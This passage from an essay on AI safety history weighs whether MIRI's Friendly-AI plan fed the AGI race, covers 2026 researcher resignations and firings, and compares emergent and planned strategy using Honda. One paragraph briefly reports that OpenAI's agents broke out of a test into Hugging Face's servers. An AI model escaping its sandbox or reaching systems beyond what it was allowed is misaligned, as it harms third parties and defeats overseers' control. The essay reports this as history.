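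Byrnes replied that this treats two of Yudkowsky's decisions as one. Yudkowsky planned to build an AI, and he also talked loudly about superintelligence and brought together people interested in it, but he could have done either without the other. Byrnes said he would be surprised if Hassabis had founded DeepMind to beat MIRI. He guessed that Hassabis saw MIRI as a safety group with no prospect of building anything powerful, especially as DeepMind took a completely different technical direction. Byrnes conceded that the talking had probably brought AGI closer, but added that it had also created the field of alignment and that Wei Dai himself had called for more such talk in 2004. Byrnes's own default was to tell people when their lives are at risk.

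Byrnes admitted that he was not there at the time, but the evidence supports what he said about rivalry. No founder of DeepMind or OpenAI is known to have said they were racing MIRI, and Altman wanted to beat Google.

His two categories, warning the public and trying to build a Friendly AI, leave out direct help to a developer, such as introducing two men who want to build AGI to a rich investor. The duty to tell people about a danger doesn't require such help. Yudkowsky's contribution to this history is easiest to see in that introduction. If one person bears some responsibility for DeepMind starting in 2010 rather than a few years later, the introduction matters more than anything MIRI wrote about its plans.

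Wei Dai could also make a better argument than the one about rivalry. Yudkowsky justified MIRI's plan by saying "Someone has to do it", and anyone who trusts himself more than his competitors can use the same justification. Altman used it against Google in 2015, and Anthropic's founders used a version of it in 2021. They could have arrived at it without MIRI, since scientists who feared a German atomic bomb reasoned the same way in 1939. But an organization that tells the world that AGI is coming, that it will decide the future, and that the right people must get there first should expect some listeners to conclude that they are the right people. In that sense the race was predictable, even if nobody in it was competing with MIRI.

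It is very uncertain how much this sped up AI development. Advances in deep learning after 2012 had little to do with the safety community, and Google, Facebook and Baidu were all hiring AI researchers by 2014. Somebody would surely have scaled up neural networks anyway. The early safety organizations may have changed who did it first, how soon, and how openly developers aimed at AGI. Safety research probably sped up development too. Training on human feedback began as alignment research and later helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough to attract millions of users, although commercial developers had strong reasons to find something like it themselves.

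The claim about the pause has some support. *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas 2026) notes that Coefficient Giving has never directly funded advocacy for a pause. Douglas also reports, with less confidence, that a prominent shared office for AI safety groups withdrew MIRI's access because MIRI was too confrontational. This evidence counts more against the funders' desire for good relations with the companies than against MIRI's 2013 plan. By the time anyone was seriously campaigning for a pause, MIRI was among the campaigners and was facing consequences for it.

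Wei Dai suspects that Yudkowsky's confidence in building Friendly AI also drew people away from work on human intelligence, but he has no direct evidence. Another participant in the discussion offered a more mundane explanation. In recent years, whenever he suggested that someone fund such work, people said they had assumed MIRI was already doing it.

### Staying or leaving in 2026

The old dispute about building AGI in order to make it safe has become a question about careers. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his statement, which said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. Others had resigned with similar warnings. The difference this time was that important staff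 still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Public attention to the risk rose sharply over the following days (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*), and it rose further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

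Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he described former colleagues who were terrified of the systems they were building and felt trapped, because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped and they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. He was moving to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, because he thought governments would never restrain AI development while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening at the frontier.

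Yoshua Bengio went further on 8 October in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), which addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing research he loved. He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the claim that America must reach self-improving AI before China, and the similar claim each company makes about its competitors. He was also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. It had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, and he wrote that it lacked time and people. His recruiting does not make him wrong, but LawZero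 is another attempt by someone who fears AI to build a better version of it.

Bengio granted that staff inside the companies have far more information and resources than anyone outside. Only insiders can do some of the work, such as deciding how Anthropic trains Claude's character or installing the monitoring on OpenAI's unreleased models. Outside evaluators also depend on insiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR could investigate how this happened only because OpenAI brought it in and had employees whose job was to talk to METR.

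One of those employees was Tomek Korbak. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed him in the autumn along with two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, believed that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests. OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even on OpenAI's account, people who do this work must share sensitive information with outsiders, and their employer decides when they have shared too much.

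The argument that a worse person would take the job is stronger for some employees than for others. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. If Anthropic can easily replace him, his departure doesn't reduce safety, and if it can't, his departure slows the company a little, which is what he wants. But if someone who designs a model's safeguards leaves and is hard to replace, the model is less safe. Bengio's appeal is therefore weakest for the people he names, those who prioritize safety, unless their work mainly helps the company release its next model sooner. Many of them could probably tell whether it does, but their salaries, shares and friendships make it much more comfortable to conclude that they should stay.

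Douglas thinks influence from inside AI companies and pressure from outside work best together, so he does not want everyone to leave. But he thinks money, status and job prospects have drawn too many people inside, and he has heard of applicants who join safety fellowships mainly as a fast route into a leading AI company. He expects this attraction to grow because a large amount of new money for AI safety is coming from Anthropic's employees and OpenAI's foundation. Much of the field, whose main funder paid for a seat on an AI company's board in 2017, may soon depend on wealth that the AI companies created.

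## Was the field's course an emergent strategy, or does it only look like one afterwards?

Nobody in 2005 was aiming for the AI safety field of 2026. One funder pays for much of it, most of its researchers study neural networks, people from its own circles run a leading AI company, and its oldest institute campaigns for a worldwide halt. The fact that this pattern formed without a plan is not enough to make it an emergent strategy, because almost any history with a surprising outcome would then qualify and the label would explain nothing.

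### Can a field have a strategy at all?

Mintzberg defined a strategy as a pattern in a stream of decisions, and the members of a field make many decisions. A field has no director or budget, and nobody can intend anything on its behalf, but three of the types of strategy that Mintzberg and Waters listed (consensus, unconnected and imposed) need no common intention. They devised these types for people inside one organization, but the types also work for a field if one treats each institute, company and funder as a member.

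The field's clearest common pattern is the move from theories of ideal agents to experiments on neural networks. If this was a consensus strategy, the groups adjusted to one another, as the filmmakers at the National Film Board did when they copied the first long film. If the move was imposed, the groups would have made it even if they had never met, because the technology left them little else to study. The two explanations are hard to separate because most of the groups knew one another and the technology was changing at the same time.

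MIRI is the best evidence that the field's course was not an imposed strategy. It saw the same advances as everyone else, and in 2017 it responded by putting its main effort into an alternative to neural networks. The advances therefore made one direction attractive but did not force organizations to take it. MIRI's confidential programme was deliberate within MIRI, but from the field's point of view it was an unconnected strategy.

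"Consensus" has a weakness too. People can adjust to one another only if they know roughly what the others are doing, and in this field they sometimes guessed wrong. For instance, some assumed that MIRI was already working on increasing human intelligence, and so adjusted to a plan MIRI did not have.

The field has no common pattern in how it deals with the companies building AGI. MIRI wants them to stop, while Anthropic, which donors to the same community helped finance, is one of them. Mintzberg and Waters held that even an emergent strategy requires consistent action, so on this question the field has several conflicting strategies. The subject of its research did converge, partly through imitation and partly because of what the companies were building. From 2016, a dominant funder also provided some of the direction that leaders would provide in an organization.

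### Ansoff against Mintzberg

Management researchers have argued for decades about how much of strategy is emergent. Igor Ansoff, author of *Corporate Strategy* (1965), was the best-known advocate of systematic planning. In 1990 Mintzberg attacked what he called the "design school", the theory that leaders should first work out a strategy and then have the organization carry it out. Ansoff replied in *Critique of Henry Mintzberg's 'The design school'* (1991), arguing that the attack was deficient in both its method and its facts. He then applied the same two tests to Mintzberg's own principles and concluded that they did not match companies' observed behavior.

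Mintzberg's reply, *Learning 1, Planning 0*, relied heavily on one case, Honda's success in selling motorcycles to Americans. He argued that proper planning would have eliminated the product that succeeded, Honda's small motorcycle, at the outset. He accepted that companies need both planning and learning, but insisted that learning has to come first.

Ansoff and Mintzberg did not always address each other's arguments. Ansoff said he belonged to a "holistic school", which considered both how organizations plan strategies and how they carry them out, and that Mintzberg had overlooked it. In recollections of the dispute recorded by Puyt and Antoniou (2026) in *Perspectives in Strategy*, Mintzberg said he remembered nothing about a holistic school. He did remember wanting to write his doctoral thesis on Ansoff's kind of planning, and dropping the idea when a dean rejected his proposal. Puyt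 and Antoniou call the debate "never definitively settled".

Michael Porter, the Harvard authority on competitive strategy, objected more bluntly than Ansoff. In a 2007 interview quoted in Mintzberg's *Mike—you should have been here yesterday*, Porter took Mintzberg to be telling managers not to develop a strategy in advance, and said he completely rejected the premise. This exaggerates Mintzberg's position. In *Need a strategy?*, Mintzberg (2016) compared strategies to weeds in a garden and advised managers to watch for promising ones, protect them, and pull up destructive ones as soon as they notice them.

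Mintzberg's position is hard to refute partly because it allows for so much. In *Reflecting on the Strategy Process*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he and a co-author sorted theories of strategy into ten schools and asked whether these describe different processes or different parts of the same process. They answered yes to both. That may well be true of strategy in general, but a theory this broad cannot predict what any particular organization will do.

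### Three accounts of Honda

Honda set up a subsidiary in the United States in 1959, and by 1974 it had 43 percent of the American motorcycle market. Britain's own motorcycle industry was collapsing, and in 1975 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) wrote a report for the British government that explained Honda's success. According to BCG, Honda's huge sales in Japan lowered its costs, which let it undercut its rivals in small motorcycles and then in larger ones. Readers thought the report described a brilliant plan.

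Richard Pascale, a management scholar, interviewed the executives Honda had sent to America and published a very different account in 1984. Kihachiro Kawashima, the head of the subsidiary, told him that they had no strategy beyond seeing whether they could sell something. They brought four models and expected the larger ones to do best. But on American roads these leaked oil and their clutches failed, and Kawashima had to recall them. That left the 50cc Super Cub, which his team began to sell through sporting goods and hardware stores. Honda sold 1,315 motorcycles in America in 1960 and 227,600 in 1965.

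In *Learning from Japan?*, Mair (1999) compared seven theories that used Honda as evidence, several of which contradicted one another. He also presented facts that do not fit Pascale's story of happy accidents. According to a company history that Mair cites, Takeo Fujisawa, Honda's chief strategist, had intended from the start for the Super Cub to be important in America, and had overruled managers who wanted to begin in other countries. Honda had also been selling small motorcycles through Japanese bicycle shops since 1952, so selling through unusual outlets in America was less of a discovery than it seemed.

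Where a history ends matters as much as which facts it includes. In 1966 the American boom in small motorcycles collapsed, and Honda's monthly sales fell from an average of 20,000 to as few as 2,000. Honda recovered later in the decade with larger machines, the kind it had originally expected to sell. Its original plan looks like a bad one rescued by a lucky accident if the history ends in 1965, but reasonable and a few years early if it ends in 1975.

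*Decision-Making by Precedent and the Founding of American Honda* (Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron, 2016) proposes a third reading. In the spring of 1960, when Honda was struggling in America, the department store Montgomery Ward offered to sell 650 Super Cubs a year. Kawashima refused without consulting Fujisawa. He was not following orders, and a manager who just seized opportunities would have accepted. But Fujisawa had once given up a large and profitable customer in Japan because he did not want Honda to depend on another company's production plans. The paper concludes that Kawashima did what he supposed Fujisawa would have done, and that such a strategy is neither deliberate nor emergent. This is plausible, but a resemblance between two decisions does not prove that one guided the other, and much of the evidence comes from interviews about four decades or more after the events.

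They quote the strategy scholar Richard Rumelt, who thought BCG's data could not prove that Honda had intended its course, and Pascale's could not rule out a coherent logic behind it. Kay (2004) went further in *Driving through the spin on Honda's big success*, writing that every academic and consultant, himself included, had read Honda through preconceptions, and that "there is no true story".

Kay is too pessimistic, because dated evidence can rule out some stories. In 1960 Honda opened a very large factory for the Super Cub, and Fujisawa described it as a step toward becoming an international company. This rules out the story that Honda stumbled into exporting without any plan, though it does not show that anyone foresaw which model Americans would buy. In AI safety, dated evidence cannot recover everything that people had in mind, but it can test particular claims about why they changed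 course.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

Every change of plan in the field's history has at least four competing explanations. They are easier to tell apart if one decides beforehand what evidence each would leave.

| Explanation | Evidence to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| The organization learned from its results | It reported disappointing results before the change and gave them as the reason |
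| Outside events forced the change | The change came soon after the event, and other groups that faced the same event changed in the same way |
| Its members had different plans all along | Earlier documents show the disagreement, and the new plan is one that somebody already favored |
| It drifted and later called this a strategy | The work changed before anyone decided that it should, and the reasons appeared only afterwards |

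Three turning points at MIRI are a fair test of this question because each was documented at the time. MIRI narrowed its work to research in 2013, ended its confidential programme in 2020, and turned to campaigning in 2023 and 2024.

The best explanation for the 2013 change is that the people involved had different plans. Muehlhauser and the donors already favored a move to research, and the new bylaws were a compromise between him and Yudkowsky. Poor results do not explain the change, since the institute had just reported meeting most of its outreach goals. Outside events do not explain it either. Deep learning had its first great successes in 2012, but in October 2013 Yudkowsky still believed that neural networks had lost. There was also some drift, since the institute's staff had done little toward building an AI, and the new bylaws brought its stated aims closer to its actual work.

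In 2020, MIRI did learn from results. Soares gave up the project because progress was slow, as he had reported a year earlier. MIRI was not short of money, and ChatGPT was still two years away. But MIRI learned very little from the failure, because Soares could not identify its cause and so did not know what to try instead. Outside events also had some influence, through his belief that little time was left.

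Outside events mattered most in MIRI's change of strategy in 2023 and 2024, but they did not force it. MIRI cited GPT-4 and the public reaction to Yudkowsky's article, and within a year it had adopted its new strategy of campaigning for a halt. Open Philanthropy faced the same events and instead expanded its funding of research and policy. MIRI responded differently because it had already lost faith in technical work. Its members also had different plans, as Thiergart's written dissent shows, but MIRI did not adopt hers.

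This last change looks the most like an emergent strategy. But the pattern before the formal plan consisted of only three public appearances by one man within a few months, whereas Mintzberg's group usually looked for patterns over decades. If the public had ignored Yudkowsky's article, nobody would now call those appearances a strategy. It is safer to say that MIRI tried something, liked the response and made a plan to do more of it.

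Across the three cases, money affected the size of MIRI's projects more than their direction. Larger donations let MIRI hire engineers for the confidential programme, but its researchers had already begun the underlying work.

Drift is the hardest explanation to rule out, because an organization that drifted and later wrote a convincing account of its reasons will leave much the same documents as one that had those reasons from the start. The best protection against being misled is an account that embarrasses the people who wrote it, as MIRI's 2020 admission does. Evidence of disagreement inside the institute deserves more weight than MIRI's description of 2013 as a sensible division of labor, because that description does not embarrass MIRI.

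### What hindsight does to the evidence

Participants have misremembered these events in ways that documents can correct. In the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Habryka at first doubted that building a Friendly AI had been MIRI's main plan. After rereading the old posts, he was more convinced that there had been a real strategic debate, in which a number of people argued for building it and against increasing human intelligence first. He added that work on human intelligence now looks like a much better bet to him. He made that judgment knowing how alignment research turned out, so it does not show that those who favored building a Friendly AI reasoned badly at the time.

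Another participant had always thought that Yudkowsky approved of work on human intelligence and just happened to be doing something else. This participant was surprised by a passage in one of Yudkowsky's papers that mildly rejected putting such work first. If someone who worked in the field at the time could miss this, later historians who rely on interviews will miss much more.

The choice of cases also biases the evidence. Mair found that all seven theories treated Honda as an unbroken success, although it had serious crises in 1954, 1966, 1969 and the early 1990s. In AI safety, the favorite examples of unplanned success are Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the training program MATS. Suppose a funder makes 50 small experimental grants, of which one becomes MATS and 49 come to nothing. Ten years later, people tell the story of MATS, and nobody writes the history of the other 49. That story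 shows that unplanned work can succeed but not how often, which a funder choosing between planned and unplanned work would need to know.

How a history portrays MIRI depends on when the history ends, as it did for Honda. A history ending in 2022 would describe an institute whose main research had failed and that had found nothing to replace it. By late 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown, a historian could present the same institute as early to an important idea, though that account may change again in another few years.

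### Was it worth having a plan?

The best argument for deliberate planning is that people can recognize a failure only if they have said what they were trying to do. Muehlhauser could review the 2011 plan goal by goal because the institute had written the goals down. Soares could call the confidential programme a failure because MIRI had said it was meant to produce a more transparent way of building AI, and the programme had not done so. A group that follows whatever seems promising can always find something that went well, and so can a group whose plan is as broad as Open Philanthropy's was in 2016.

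Planning also has an advantage where mistakes do serious damage. Michael Goold, who had worked on the BCG report, answered Mintzberg by pointing out that the British motorcycle makers were nearly bankrupt and could not afford to learn by trial and error. Honda could, because its early mistakes in America led only to a recall and some embarrassment. MIRI's view of AGI is an extreme version of Goold's point, since the first serious mistake with a superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. But this applies much less to running an institute than to building an AGI. MIRI could try a line of research for four years and then drop it, losing mainly money and time.

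Mintzberg's advice about weeds has the same limitation. It works if managers notice a destructive weed while they can still pull it up. Yudkowsky's introduction of DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel in 2010 was one conversation among many at a conference. Google owned DeepMind by the time anyone could see how much the introduction might have mattered.

The strongest case against planning is that these plans relied on predictions nobody could make. The agent-foundations agenda depended on the builders of AGI choosing a theory of reasoning for their system, but the companies trained neural networks instead, so a more detailed plan would have been wrong in more places. Strict planning might also have led the field to discard some of its most useful products, much as Mintzberg thought it would have eliminated the Super Cub. A planner at FHI in 2009 might well have told Bostrom to finish the book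 he had promised. Writing down an aim also doesn't guarantee that anyone will check progress toward it. The Singularity Institute said for years that it would build a Friendly AI, but it seems never to have formally asked whether it was getting closer.

Wei Dai draws a harsher conclusion from the same history in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. He argues that people are terrible at strategic thinking, and that this may add even more to the danger from AI than their slow progress in philosophy. He asks why so few people argued against MIRI's plan if it was bad on the evidence available at the time, and whether it was anybody's job to do so. As a student, he read a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge describing several routes to superhuman intelligence, and he expected whole academic disciplines to form around the question of which one humanity should take. He suggests that future AI systems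 might need to be better strategists than people, but he considers this risky in itself and would still prefer to slow AI down.

Habryka is more forgiving. He points out that many of those who wanted to build a Friendly AI also worked on other approaches, said openly that they might fail, and promised to change course if they did. He thinks they kept that promise when MIRI gave up its confidential research. This is a kind of planning under deep uncertainty, in which people who cannot predict the future prepare to revise their plans. Karnofsky used another kind in 2016, when he favored grants that would be useful in many scenarios.

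A promise to change course is much more useful if it specifies what would trigger the change. In its 2017 plan, MIRI publicly set targets for staff and spending but didn't name any research result it expected by a particular date. Soares therefore had to judge for himself when slow progress had become failure.
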